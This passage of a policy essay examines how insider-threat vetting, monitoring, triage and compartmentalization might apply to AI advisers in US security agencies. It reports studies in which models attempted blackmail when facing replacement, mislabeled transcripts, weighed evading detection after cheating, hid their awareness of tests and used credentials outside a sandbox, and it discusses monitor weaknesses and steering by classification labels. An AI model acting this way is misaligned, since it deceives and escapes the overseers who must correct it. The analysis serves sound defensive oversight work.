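Financial checks are the clearest example of vetting that doesn't carry over to a model, which has no bank account. Background investigators check credit records because debt can tempt people to sell secrets, as it tempted Ames, and bank records eventually led to his arrest. Checks for grievance are nearly as hard to carry over, because a model doesn't get angry about missing a promotion. Schulte's quarrels and Manning's distress were visible to the people around them for months.

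Graves says that AI models do not betray anyone for money, ideology, coercion or ego. This is probably right about money but less certain about ideology. Manning and Snowden said they were informing the public, and Montes thought her government was wrong about Cuba. When Claude Mythos Preview mislabeled transcripts in a way that would preserve future models' refusals, it also put something it had learned to value ahead of accuracy. Nobody knows whether a model values anything in the sense that Montes did, but an agency can test for this behavior by giving a model tasks on subjects where its training may have left strong leanings and checking whether its work is slanted.

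The prospect of prison deters some people. Ames said that he might never have started if he had known he would face a polygraph the following year. Ames and Hanssen got life sentences, Schulte got 40 years, Montes 25 and Teixeira 15. Manning got 35, but President Obama commuted the sentence after she had served about seven. Prison can't deter a model. The nearest equivalent is to threaten it with deletion or replacement, which could easily make matters worse. In the blackmail experiment, the threat of replacement was usually enough by itself to make Claude Opus 4 attempt blackmail.

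Removing a bad model still protects the agency, as locking up Ames did, and the agency can do it without a trial. But it must also work out which of the model's past work to distrust. Graves argues that a damage assessment would have to cover the analysis a model had shaped as well as the model itself, since a company can repair its model but cannot withdraw an intelligence estimate. If the agency has kept a record of what the model read and wrote, it can give the same reports to another model or a human analyst and compare the results, which nobody can do with Montes's 16 years of judgments.

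Punishment also still deters the people who work with the model, because officials can lose their careers if they give an agent too much access or notice something wrong and keep quiet. The Air National Guard held 15 people responsible for failing to stop Teixeira, and an agency could treat an AI adviser's supervisors the same way.

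## Insider-threat monitoring applied to AI

In nearly all of these leak cases, somebody noticed a warning sign and did too little about it. Since 2011 the United States has had a government-wide program for finding such signs and acting on them. It addresses the insider threat, the risk that someone with authorized access will use it, knowingly or not, to do harm. Its designers had only people in mind, so an agency that wants to monitor an AI adviser has to work out which of the program's methods still apply.

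### How the program watches people

President Obama signed *Executive Order 13587* (2011) the year after Manning's leak. It requires every agency that uses a classified computer network to run a program for detecting insider threats and to report each year on its own compliance. It also set up a task force, led by the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence, to write minimum standards for the whole executive branch. Obama issued them in the *National Insider Threat Policy and Minimum Standards* (November 2012).

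The *National Insider Threat Policy* defines an insider as "any person" with authorized access to government resources. The standards give insider-threat staff access to records from across the agency, including polygraph reports, foreign travel records, financial disclosures, print logs, and payroll and disciplinary files. Staff combine these records because most signs mean little separately. Many people have debts or print documents in the evening, but the two together may justify a closer look.

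The standards also require *user activity monitoring*, the recording and analysis of what people do on classified networks. According to the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Insider Threat Guide* (2024), a monitoring system must at least record keystrokes, capture screens and the full content of applications such as email and chat, and keep copies of files. It must also let staff set triggers, which are rules that raise an alarm when, for example, someone copies 500 files to a disk after midnight. Employees sign an agreement acknowledging the monitoring, and a banner on the network reminds them of it.

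Agencies vet people as well as monitoring them. Officials judge applicants for a clearance against 13 *adjudicative guidelines*, which cover matters such as allegiance, foreign influence, money, alcohol and the handling of protected information. They weigh the guidelines together, so an old debt that an applicant is repaying is not necessarily disqualifying. Agencies used to repeat background investigations every five or ten years. Under a reform called Trusted Workforce 2.0, they are moving to *continuous vetting*, in which automated checks of criminal, financial and other records alert them to a new arrest or bankruptcy.

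When something looks wrong, insider-threat staff make a preliminary inquiry and pass serious cases to security officials, an inspector general or the police. If secrets may have reached a foreign power, the law requires the agency to tell the FBI immediately.

It is hard to say how well these methods work. Paul Martin, who once led the British government's authority on personnel security, and Sarah Mercer of the Alan Turing Institute write in *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025) that many of the field's established practices have little empirical support. Ames passed two polygraph tests while spying. An agency that copies the human program for AI would be adopting methods whose effectiveness nobody has measured well.

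### Signals that vanish and signals that remain

The insider-threat program for humans depends on signs that a person is in trouble, has changed or is doing something unusual. The table compares some of these signs with their nearest equivalents for an AI adviser.

| Signal | What it can suggest about a person | Nearest equivalent for an AI adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Finances | Debt or sudden wealth can point to bribery | None in the model, though its developer has owners and investors |
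| Travel and foreign contacts | Unreported trips or meetings can point to recruitment | Foreign text that enters its context |
| Grievances | A dispute or missed promotion can come before a leak | A conflict between its instructions and its training, or a plan to replace it |
| Working hours | Being alone in the office at 2 a.m. is unusual | None in the model, but its user's hours still matter |
| Downloads | Bulk copying is unusual | The same, but large transfers are often routine |

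Insider-threat monitoring loses almost all of its financial signal when applied to AI. In place of debts and criminal associates, Martin and Mercer suggest examining the model's training data. That would be useful, but agencies usually can't inspect a commercial developer's training data.

Foreign contact, which is rare for a human analyst, is constant for an AI adviser. An analyst who has lunch with a foreign diplomat files a report about it. An adviser that works on Iraqi ports may read hundreds of foreign documents a day, so an alarm for each would be useless. Security staff would do better to look for a change in what the adviser does after it reads a document, such as a request for files unrelated to the question.

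An agency can search its own files for the conditions that provoked misconduct in Anthropic's blackmail experiment, which is easier than detecting resentment in a human employee. For example, if a procurement office plans to replace its AI adviser, staff can check beforehand whether the adviser can read the emails about the replacement.

The required monitoring tools also capture only part of what an AI adviser does. An agent calls other programs directly, so there may be no keystrokes or screen to record. When the fuel analyst asks a question, the retrieval software might place thirty reports in the adviser's context. A tool on the analyst's computer would record the question and the answer but not the reports, because the retrieval happens on a server, so the agency would need to log the retrieval there too.

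User activity monitoring is weakest in special access programs, where it may soon matter most. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center acknowledges that agencies have had difficulty installing it there, and some rely on additional local auditing. The Pentagon wants to put frontier models in these programs next, among other places.

### What an agency can observe in a model but not in a person

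An AI adviser receives only what software passes to it, so an agency can keep a complete log of the documents the adviser received, the tools it used and everything it wrote. A person, by contrast, can memorize a page and repeat it at home, as Montes did, without any computer recording it.

Many classified retrieval systems delete each session when it ends, which protects secrets but also destroys evidence an investigator would need. It would be better to delete the session from the adviser's storage and keep a copy where neither the adviser nor its users can reach it. That copy would be very sensitive. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center recommends classifying monitoring data as highly as the most sensitive material it came from, and some agencies keep such data on separate private networks.

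A model also allows *repeatable tests*. Suppose an adviser's summary is a little too favorable to a shipping company, and someone suspects a hidden loyalty. Staff can replace the company's name with a competitor's throughout the file and run the task 100 times with each name. If the summaries are consistently more favorable when the file uses the original name, staff have found a bias. If the name makes no difference, the original summary was probably fair. Nobody can do this with an analyst, who would remember the first version. The agency needs to keep the exact version of the model, because an update could remove the behavior or introduce a new one.

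The newest source of evidence is partial inspection of a model's internal activity. Graves describes an Anthropic technique called Natural Language Autoencoders, which translates some of the number patterns inside a model into ordinary sentences. In one case, Claude Mythos Preview cheated on a training task, and the translation suggested that it was considering how to avoid detection, which its visible answer might not have revealed.

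The translation is only partial, so an agency should treat it as a lead to investigate. The technique also requires access to the model's internals, which a customer who only sends questions to a commercial model doesn't have.

### Nine real alarms in a thousand

Even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms when the thing it looks for is rare. Suppose an agency's AI advisers handle 1,000,000 sessions a day, of which 10 are harmful. A monitor catches 90 percent of the harmful sessions and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the rest:

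- Real alarms: 10 × 0.9 = 9
- False alarms: 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

Staff would get about 1,009 alarms a day, and only one in 112 would be real. In general, if p is the share of sessions that are harmful, t is the share of those that the monitor catches and f is its false-alarm rate, then

share of alarms that are real = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

When harmful sessions are this rare, catching more of them hardly raises the share of alarms that are real. A monitor that caught all ten would raise that share from 0.9 to 1.0 percent, while halving the false-alarm rate would raise it to 1.8 percent. For half the alarms to be real, the monitor could flag only about one harmless session in 111,000.

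If each alarm took ten minutes to check, the work would require 21 full-time reviewers, and each would find a real case about once every two and a half days. The reviewers would probably become careless, as Claude Code users did when they had to approve too many actions.

The human program has the same difficulty. In SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026), Mika Aalto, who heads the security company Hoxhunt, compared the search for insiders to looking for "needles in boxes of needles". But investigators of people have to be cautious because a false alarm can wreck a career, whereas a false alarm about an AI session delays someone's work. An agency could automatically pause all 1,009 flagged sessions and interrupt only about one in a thousand of all sessions.

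The nine real alarms may also have a single cause. If that cause is a fault in the model's weights, the agency can discover it by confirming one alarm, without catching all ten harmful sessions, and then look for the same fault in every copy. This advantage disappears when the harm comes from one user's request or one hostile document.

### What automated triage changes

An agency could use a second AI system to examine the alarms and pass only the more serious ones to people. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency already does something similar when it investigates applicants for security clearances. One of its officials described using AI to make "these little tiny decisions" before bringing the matter to a human (DiMolfetta, 2026, *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*).

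Suppose the triage system correctly dismisses 95 percent of the false alarms and wrongly dismisses 10 percent of the real ones:

| Arrangement | Alarms for people to check | Real ones among them | Harmful sessions missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor alone | 1,009 | 9 | 1 |
| Monitor and triage | 58 | 8.1 | 1.9 |

Triage reduces the workload enough that two people could now check the alarms, and about one in seven would be real. However, the agency misses nearly twice as many harmful sessions, because triage can discard real alarms and can't recover sessions that the monitor never flagged.

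The calculation assumes that the triage system judges each alarm independently, but a copy of the monitor or the adviser might not. Martin and Mercer recommend having models from different vendors check one another, and the judging experiment by Lynch and colleagues supports this.

The triage system also gains power, because it decides which alarms people see. Checking a random sample of the alarms it dismisses would reveal mistakes slowly. It dismisses about 951 alarms a day, of which 0.9 are real on average, so someone who read 50 of them every day would find a real one about every three weeks. The agency would learn much faster by planting known harmful sessions among the alarms and counting how many the system passes on to people.

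Triage is least effective against steering. A summary that opens with the less worrying of two interpretations breaks no rule and would not count as harmful in any single session, so staff would have to compare many summaries on the same subject to notice the slant.

### The gap in coverage, and Apollo's remedy

The 2012 policy defines an insider as a person, so it doesn't plainly cover an AI adviser. Pistillo and colleagues identified this gap in a June 2026 memorandum for Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. They found similar wording in a 2016 defense law and the Pentagon's insider-threat instruction, which both refer to "a person", and in the rules for contractors, which refer to "personnel".

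Pistillo and colleagues say that most, but not all, of the frameworks have this gap. The glossary of the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's guide defines a user as an individual or a "process acting on behalf of an individual". An agent that searches files for an analyst fits that definition quite well, so an agency could start monitoring it as a user without waiting for a new order. The definition fits less well for an agent that maintains servers overnight on no particular person's behalf, and the guide's definition of user activity monitoring refers only to individuals.

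The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency revised its insider-threat guide in September 2026 for the first time in six years. According to SecureWorld, the new material on AI covers its use to deceive employees but not the risk from AI systems themselves. In October the same agency, the National Security Agency and the National Institute of Standards and Technology published ten practices for handling incidents with rogue AI agents, from preparation and detection to recovery and reporting. Following them would better prepare an agency for a runaway agent, but they are voluntary (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*), whereas the insider-threat standards bind the executive branch.

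Pistillo and colleagues recommend at least the following for AI models in sensitive government work:

- *Adversarial testing*, in circumstances like those of the actual job, to find out what a model can do with its access and what it tends to do.
- *Continuous monitoring*, which reports attempts at misconduct and blocks them promptly.
- *Control measures*, which prevent harm even from a model that has got past the tests and the monitoring.

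Testing models for the particular job is sensible because their conduct varied so much between conditions in the blackmail experiment. Continuous monitoring is also feasible if an agency accepts many false alarms and lets software pause sessions automatically. The control measures deserve the most weight because they don't depend on anyone recognizing misconduct, but the memorandum describes them in the least detail.

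The memorandum also calls for rules on which behaviors should disqualify a model from access, similar to the adjudicative guidelines used for people. Such rules would be hard to write. A zero-tolerance rule against using credentials a model wasn't given could exclude one of the best-behaved models available, since even Claude Mythos 5.2 occasionally used credentials or files from outside its sandbox in Anthropic's tests. Officials who judge people consider the circumstances and how long ago something happened. Someone would need to work out what counts as a mitigating circumstance for a model.

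### Whether a model resembles a human insider

Pistillo and colleagues first call the potential risk from AI models functionally indistinguishable from that of human insiders. In their conclusion, they call the models themselves functionally indistinguishable from human insiders, which overstates the likeness.

The argument that AI models need the same treatment as human insiders relies on too broad a definition. It defines an insider as having authorized access and taking actions that can damage national security, intentionally or not. AI models meet both conditions, but so does a faulty backup program that deletes the wrong files, and nobody would vet a backup program as an insider.

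A defender of the memorandum could reply that a backup program does the same thing whatever the files contain, while a model can read about its own replacement and respond to it. That difference justifies watching models more closely than ordinary software. But models also differ from people in ways that affect monitoring, because thousands of copies can share one fault, and an agency can pause a copy, test it and run it again.

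The memorandum also suggests that AI models may pose a higher risk than people do, because a program already monitors people. The lack of such a program for models makes their risk greater than it could be, but doesn't show that it exceeds the risk from people. That comparison requires some idea of how often models misbehave in real work, and Pistillo and colleagues themselves caution that conduct in staged tests may not carry over.

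### Borrowing from personnel security

Martin and Mercer warn against treating machines as people, but argue that a careful analogy with personnel security can still suggest what to try with AI. They go through the measures used for people one at a time, dividing them into those taken before an organization trusts someone, those taken afterwards, and foundations such as leadership and a good security culture.

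Most pre-employment checks don't carry over directly to AI. Nobody can verify a model's right to work or look up its criminal record, though Martin and Mercer imagine that a body such as the UK's AI Security Institute might one day keep records of wrongdoing by AI systems. They compare a *model card*, a developer's description of a model and its test results, to a job applicant's CV. The comparison should worry an agency, because developers write the model cards for their own models, just as applicants write their own CVs.

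The measures that apply after hiring carry over to AI much better than those that apply before it. Access controls, automated monitoring, management oversight and the investigation of leads all have obvious counterparts. Only exit procedures lack one in the table of measures in *I'm Sorry Dave*, which looks like a mistake for agents. When the Pentagon replaces one model with another, the old agent's credentials, saved notes and scheduled tasks may remain, and somebody has to remove them, just as they would cancel a departing employee's badge.

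Several models in Anthropic's blackmail experiment turned hostile when the only threat to them was replacement. Martin and Mercer, writing a few months earlier, in early 2025, had thought this unlikely because models at the time were not self-aware. But a model doesn't need to be self-aware to act this way. As Graves explains, it may be imitating decades of stories about machines that resist shutdown. Agencies should monitor a model more closely in the weeks before its replacement, as they already do with employees who are leaving on bad terms.

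Reporting channels are also on the list, but Martin and Mercer do not test them. A channel is plainly worthwhile for staff who notice something odd about an adviser. It is less clear whether a model would misbehave less if it had a legitimate place to take a concern.

In the scenario where Atlas, an AI assistant, found evidence of an overstated safety result, models could raise the matter internally and rarely leaked it. The internal route may have kept leaks rare, but testing that would require running the same scenario with and without it. In the blackmail experiment, Anthropic deliberately closed off the decent alternatives. An agency could restore one, for instance by giving the model an independent reviewer who can delay its replacement, and measure how the rate of blackmail changes.

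A channel for AI advisers would also need a legal basis. *Executive Order 13587* bars the insider-threat program from trying to detect or deter lawful whistleblowing, but it protects disclosures by "Government employees or contractors", and an AI adviser is neither. If it sent evidence of fraud to an inspector general without permission, the agency could treat the message as a leak. The simplest solution is to let the adviser report only to a named official with the right clearance, who would have the usual protections when passing the concern on.

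### The AI counterintelligence officer

Graves would give the problem to an AI counterintelligence officer with a clearance, a background in counterintelligence and enough technical knowledge to understand a model audit. The officer would work for the agency rather than the vendor and would start each day by reviewing which agents used which data, which intelligence products they helped shape, and whether they acted differently when the stakes were high.

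An officer could measure whether an adviser omits dissenting reports more often for some readers than for others. Suppose it leaves a dissenting report out of 5 percent of its routine summaries but 20 percent of those that go to the President. There may be an innocent reason, such as a shorter page limit. The officer could test that by giving the adviser the same reports and page limit and changing only the reader.

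Graves excludes ordinary failures from the officer's job, treating wrong answers as an accuracy problem and outside break-ins as a cybersecurity problem. The officer is concerned with a trusted system that has some discretion and enough influence to shape what the agency believes. This boundary is reasonable in principle but hard to apply, because a missing report looks the same whether the adviser overlooked it or suppressed it. The officer would have to investigate many apparent accuracy problems to find out which were deliberate.

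The officer would also repeat the vetting, as agencies do with people. Graves would recheck a model when its training changes, when laboratories discover a new kind of failure, or when its mission changes. Five or ten years between checks would be far too long for models that developers replace every few months. Updates need particular attention because, as Martin and Mercer point out, a system already in use may get less scrutiny when it changes than when it arrived.

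The proposal's strength is that it makes someone responsible for checking whether the adviser still deserves trust. Graves notes that several government bodies already test AI systems or study their security, but argues that none fully addresses this question. One officer could not review a million sessions, so the job would depend on the same monitors and triage as the other safeguards. The officer would also need to see into many compartments at once, in a job uncomfortably similar to those Ames and Hanssen held. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center reports that several agencies have supervisors, peers or outside staff review their monitoring analysts' work, and an AI counterintelligence officer would need the same review.

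### Vetting a model that suspects a test

All of these proposals rely to some extent on testing, and by late 2026 models often suspected that they were being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, examines models before their release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) uses *monitorability* to mean the degree to which people can tell what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that some of the decline has come faster than the institute expected.

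Models may also suspect a test without mentioning it. Graves reports that inspection of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview suggested that they did not always say so in writing when they believed they were being tested. A tester who counts only written remarks will therefore underestimate how often models hold this belief.

A clean result is much less informative when the model suspects it is being tested, though the suspicion doesn't prove that it would behave worse elsewhere. As a rule of thumb, if a model behaves well in n independent tests, a tester can be 95 percent confident that its true failure rate is below about 3/n. After 1,000 clean tests, the limit is about 0.3 percent. If the model suspected a test in 900 of them and the tester excludes those to be cautious, only 100 remain and the limit rises to about 3 percent.

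Neither figure is nearly good enough for rare harms. A failure rate of 0.3 percent would mean 3,000 harmful sessions in a million. To rule out even the rate of 10 in a million from the earlier example, the agency would need about 300,000 tests without a failure, none of which the model recognized as a test.

Vetting by test is still worth doing because it can screen out models that misbehave often, but passing doesn't justify giving a model wider access than its job requires. People who take a polygraph also know that it is a test, and Graves concludes that monitoring in general is of little use if its subject can put on an act.

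An AI adviser may behave differently when it recognizes that it is being tested. Logs of real work avoid part of this problem because they record what the adviser did when something was at stake. Inspecting the model's internal activity helps with the rest. Apollo Research, which published the memorandum by Pistillo and colleagues, argued in May 2026 that awareness of being tested can undermine security assessments and that evaluators need deeper access to the inside of models. An agency can require such access in its contract with a developer, or use a model whose weights it holds.

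## What restriction costs in usefulness and oversight

When tests can't show that a model is trustworthy, the safest response is to give it access to less information. That also has drawbacks, and the best-known official account of them followed the attacks of September 11, 2001.

### From need to know to need to share

The 9/11 Commission concluded that resistance to sharing information was the biggest obstacle to analysis that draws on all the evidence. In January 2000 the NSA had information that would have helped identify Nawaf al Hazmi, later one of the hijackers, but it had not distributed the information and nobody asked for it. In other cases, an agency distributed information only within a compartment, or someone asked for information and the rules forbade sharing it.

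The Commission traced all of these failures to need-to-know, which works only if somebody can tell in advance who will need a piece of information. It also blamed incentives, because officials risk prosecution or dismissal for sharing too much but risk nothing for sharing too little. The Commission wanted a "need-to-share" culture instead.

Its proposal still limited access, though. A report's author would first write a version without the sources and methods, so that as many people as possible could read it. Anyone who needed more could ask, the network would grant or refuse the request under set rules, and every query would leave an audit trail. The wider access that followed lacked much of this control and let Chelsea Manning open embassy cables from around the world.

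An AI adviser could have helped with the Hazmi failure because it can search for a name in every collection it is allowed to open, without waiting for a person to think of asking. Each collection an agency closes to the adviser reduces that benefit.

### Secrets that did not need to be secret

Restriction does more harm when documents are wrongly classified. Thomas Kean, who chaired the 9/11 Commission, said that half the classified documents he had reviewed did not need to be classified (OODA Loop, 2004). That was one reader's impression of files on one subject, but other officials have reached similar conclusions. In 2018 the Information Security Oversight Office, which supervises the classification system, told the president that overclassification was hindering the sharing needed to respond to threats. The office described the system as "hamstrung by old practices and outdated technology"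 (Federation of American Scientists, 2018).

Nobody knows how large the problem is. The Knight First Amendment Institute explains that the oversight office stopped publishing government-wide counts after 2017 because the agencies' data was so poor. It also says the decisions are subjective, and that the CIA sometimes insists on keeping a document secret after the State Department has approved its release. The cost of the whole system is better documented. FCW's *Why it's time for a major tech overhaul of the classification system* (2018) put government spending on it at more than $18.3 billion in fiscal 2017, almost double the 2009 figure. Much of that money protects real secrets, so the total doesn't measure the waste.

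Wrong classification labels do more damage to an AI adviser's work than to a person's, because software combines labels mechanically, while a human analyst might notice an odd marking and query it. Suppose an adviser answers a question from ten reports that should all be Secret, and each has a 10 percent chance of being wrongly marked Top Secret. The chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. One wrong label makes the whole answer Top Secret, so about two in three answers would be withheld from readers who should have had them.

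The Pentagon has decided that some of its compartments are too restrictive. In late 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defense secretary, signed a memo to reduce the use of special access programs for space, so that the department could share more with allies and industry. John Plumb, the official in charge of space policy, said the memo "completely rewrites" a policy with roots going back 20 years (ExecutiveGov's *John Plumb on DOD's Classification Memo for Secret Space Programs*).

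### Measuring what an adviser loses

In a conversation with German, former CIA analyst Emily Harding called the choice a "Catch-22" because an AI fed enough "knows too much" and one fed too little can't do its job. The dilemma is milder for files that the task doesn't require, such as users' private mail. The hard cases are documents that would improve the answer but belong to another compartment.

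An AI adviser that can't search a compartment may not know that anything is missing. For example, it might have three reports that suggest routine trade but no access to a fourth that suggests preparation for war. It could then write a confident and well-sourced summary that is wrong. Software could warn the reader that it had withheld matching documents, but the warning would reveal that they exist.

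In September 2026 an official who requested anonymity told Vincent that 20 minutes with a paid Claude subscription at home produced as much work as four hours on government systems. That twelvefold difference is only a rough measure of lost usefulness, because it is one person's estimate and mixes several causes. The official complained that GenAI.mil had no programming interface and could not run the official's own agents or reach the inbox. Only the inbox complaint is about access to information. The two systems also ran different models, and GenAI.mil is unclassified, so compartments did not cause the delay.

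Another official at the same conference refused to look at any product that staff had not run through AI. Evidently the restricted tools are still good enough for some managers to insist on them.

An agency would want to know how much worse an adviser answers when it withholds relevant documents, but nobody seems to have published a test of this on intelligence work. The label-checking experiments with office agents instead measured how many tasks fail when software blocks an agent's actions.

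An agency could run the missing test on its own archive by giving the adviser 100 finished assignments twice, once with the full file and once with a compartment removed. Experts would grade the answers without knowing which version of the file the adviser had. They should record how often the adviser was wrong and how often it flagged thin evidence, because an adviser that flags a gap is much less dangerous than one that fills it with a guess.

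Very strict limits can also reduce security. If a task takes four hours at work but 20 minutes at home, officials have a strong incentive to do more work at home. *The AI Adoption Gap* (Vaintrob, 2025) adds that agencies drop safeguards that are too burdensome, especially in a crisis, when the safeguards matter most.

### What compartments cost an organization

AI companies face a similar choice, because a rival could save years of work by stealing their research techniques. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study, sets out five levels of protection against such theft and relies on compartments more than on any other measure.

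One request at a fictional company illustrates the levels. Dr. Chen, who chooses training data, needs to know how another team's secret training recipe depends on the data it uses.

| Level | How Dr. Chen gets an answer | What she receives |
|---|---|---|
| None | A colleague pastes the recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read | The full recipe |
| 1 | She logs in and opens the other team's files | The full recipe |
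| 2 | Her manager asks the other team's leader | A summary |
| 3 | The compartment's owner approves a transfer, which the system logs and flags | A cleaned summary |
| 4 | Two people approve, and the system marks her copy so that a leak can be traced to her | A cleaned summary |
| 5 | Office staff pass on the request, two researchers write the reply, a security officer reviews it, and couriers carry it on a storage device | A cleaned summary |

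At level 2 and above, Chen always gets a summary. The extra steps make theft much harder but don't improve the answer, and at level 5 she doesn't know whom to ask if it is unclear. She also has to trust that whoever wrote the summary understood her question, since she can't see the recipe. An official who reads an AI adviser's summary of a compartment they can't enter would be in the same position.

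Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect staff to notice the constraints at level 3 and expect levels 4 and 5 to reshape how a company works. At level 5, a person may work in only one of the most sensitive compartments. They call this rule particularly hard for AI research, where people often need to combine ideas from several fields. Intelligence analysis depends at least as much on combining sources.

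According to the study, AI tools can also leak secrets between compartments. A coding assistant that can read a company's whole codebase might show a user something from a project they aren't allowed to see. At level 4 and above, companies would have to ban AI coding assistants that run outside their own machines.

The 20 workshop participants and eight interviewees agreed about the facts more than one might expect. They generally did not deny that strong security was needed or that it was burdensome, but they disagreed about whether the protection was worth the burden. The group was small and chosen mostly for its knowledge of security, and the study does not estimate how many hours of work would be lost at each level. Still, it suggests that more evidence about threats would not settle the argument, because people also differ on how much lost work a secret is worth.

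### Using AI to draw the lines

An agency can reduce the drawbacks of restriction without giving up the protection if it labels documents more accurately. *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a trial of software to help with this on October 5, 2026. The Air Force developed the system, called the Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME). In his memo, Feinberg called for a small deployment within six months and complained that wrong classifications were "trapping vital data in stovepipes". By late November the department was rolling the system out, according to Federal News Network's *DoD rolls out new system to improve classified information handling* (2026).

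The department needs help. In a notice to companies in August, the Air Force said that hundreds of officials with authority to classify new information were using outdated programs, which led to high error rates and frequent over-classification. It also mentioned a backlog of about 140 million paper pages. At two minutes a page, one person would need more than 2,300 working years to read them.

It is less clear how much ACME will decide. If the trial succeeds, the system is to become the "single, digital authoritative reference" for the department's original classification decisions. That could mean a searchable record of officials' decisions, which would be very useful and not especially risky, or it could mean software that makes decisions now reserved for designated officials. The Pentagon did not immediately tell Lawrence which AI models it would use. The schedule also looks hurried,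 since IC News' *Air Force posts ACME RFI* shows that companies had one week to respond to the August notice.

Josh Wallin, who studies military AI at the Center for a New American Security, told Lawrence that automation could reduce the number of labels that are too strict or too loose. He thought most of the information was probably not sensitive enough for a mistake to matter much. But he warned that software could misclassify things faster than people do, that allies with weaker computer security might receive secrets sooner, and that an adversary could piece together a secret from a larger supply of declassified fragments.

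A tired clerk mislabels one report, but an automated system with a wrongly entered rule could mislabel every report the rule covers in an afternoon. Rerunning the software once the agency finds the fault would correct labels that were too strict, but the agency can't recall reports that people outside the compartment have already read.

### How accurate machine classification has been

In 2012, before today's language models, the Public Interest Declassification Board, an official advisory body, argued that predictive software and automatic labeling could make classification more consistent and speed up declassification. The board's letter to Congress (2025) reports that it was still meeting about federal pilots and commercial tools in 2024.

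Few accuracy figures have been published. In September 2025, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory released *Artificial Intelligence for Derivative Security Classification*, in which Gelbard and Hamilton trained several models on declassified government documents to predict each document's original classification level. The models had to work from the content, so official markings left in the text were a problem. Errors from scanning old paper were also a problem.

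The best model, DeBERTa, correctly labeled just over 70 percent of the Top Secret documents and gave the rest a lower label. Its average score across the levels was 0.75, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed documents and false alarms. Older methods had similar overall accuracy but missed more of the Top Secret documents.

DeBERTa is far smaller than the models the Pentagon uses now, and a current model would probably do better. But a better model would not fix the scoring, which Gelbard and Hamilton based on the labels officials had originally chosen. They caution that those labels are uncertain. If Kean was even roughly right, many of the labels were too strict, and a model that matched them perfectly would over-classify as much as people do. They suggest giving the model the official classification guides, which would at least tie its answers to written rules. The test also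 used documents that the government had agreed to release, so the results are weak evidence of how a model would handle the most sensitive secrets.

The safest first use is probably to let the software suggest changes and leave the decision to a person. FCW reported that most decisions concern entire documents, but a model could mark the two paragraphs in a report that identify a source, and an official could then release the other thirty. That would make the shareable version the 9/11 Commission proposed much easier to produce.

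### A classifier that sees across every compartment

A system like ACME is an AI adviser with unusually wide access. IC News describes its task as managing classification rules throughout their life cycle, including the digital guides to what is secret. To label a document from {NAVY}, the system needs the {NAVY} guide, which lists what that compartment protects. If it holds the guides for every compartment, it has an overview of the department's secrets even before it opens a report.

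An AI adviser that labels documents would help decide what everyone else sees, including other AI advisers. Permission software would treat its labels as fixed. A label that is slightly too strict could keep a report from an analyst who would have objected to a policy, or from a competing adviser that would have caught an error. Over-classification is so common that the label wouldn't look suspicious. Compartments therefore make it possible for an adviser to steer decisions through its labels, without writing a misleading sentence.

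An agency can reduce that power by using a separate instance to label each compartment's documents, working only from that compartment's guide. It could also require a written reason and a named official's approval for any label that moves a report into a stricter compartment. Staff could plant documents whose correct labels they already know and check for labels that are too strict as well as too loose, since a test that looked only for loose labels would reward a system for hiding information.

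### Errors and misuse that inspectors can't see

Compartmentalization keeps information from overseers as well as from spies. The Knight First Amendment Institute argues that over-classification leaves lawmakers unable to judge whether the government's actions are lawful or effective. They would be equally unable to judge an AI adviser's mistakes. If an adviser in a special access program repeatedly overstated a threat, only the few people admitted to the program could notice, and they might be the people who benefited from the overstatement.

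Misuse is harder still to detect. If the head of a program asked its AI adviser for damaging material about a critic in Congress, as an aide to Lyndon Johnson once asked the FBI, no clerk could refuse or tell somebody. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* makes the general point that governments are accountable partly because staff can refuse or delay unlawful orders, as several South Korean commanders did in 2024. A compartment that once needed thirty people might need only five with an AI adviser, which would improve secrecy but leave fewer people who could notice misuse.

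Neither AI companies nor legislatures can easily fill the gap in oversight. Forethought points out that government contracts often forbid AI companies to keep any data, so a company may never learn how an agency used its model. Legislatures often lack both the access and the technical staff.

Records law may not help much either. In August 2026 the National Archives advised agencies that using AI doesn't automatically create a federal record and that no single approach fits every case (Graham 2026, *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records*). According to *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says* (Will 2026), AI use for "personal convenience" falls outside the retention rules. That exemption is sensible for help with wording an email, but if agencies read it broadly, it could also cover the rough summary that persuaded an official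 before the formal paper was written. Ramzanali and Mullins (2026), in *Federal Employees’ AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances*, warn that an agency that keeps no records of its AI interactions in effect insulates its decisions from oversight.

In a June memorandum, President Trump ordered new policy within 90 days on how agencies govern AI in national security systems, including reporting requirements (MeriTalk). Congress would learn little from reports that stay inside the executive branch.

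AI advisers could make oversight easier if outsiders could see their logs, because an adviser leaves a far fuller record than a clerk. Forethought proposes that agencies log all government use of AI, that the law treat these logs as federal records, and that software flag suspicious behavior to a court or a congressional committee. It also proposes strengthening the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, and letting whistleblowers in national security speak to Congress directly.

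Control of the logs is crucial for compartments. The head of a program shouldn't be able to delete them or decide who may read them. An inspector general could have a standing right to read any compartment's logs, and any refusal could trigger a notice to a congressional committee. Few inspectors should have this right, and their searches should be logged too.

### Advisers that see more than the people checking them

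People can check an AI adviser's work only if they can read its sources. If the adviser searches with the user's own permissions, the user can in principle always read them. But briefings for senior officials are still hard to check. A minister or senior general may belong to twenty compartments but have ten minutes to read a briefing. The staff who would normally check it belong to one or two compartments each, so none of them can follow an argument that draws on six.

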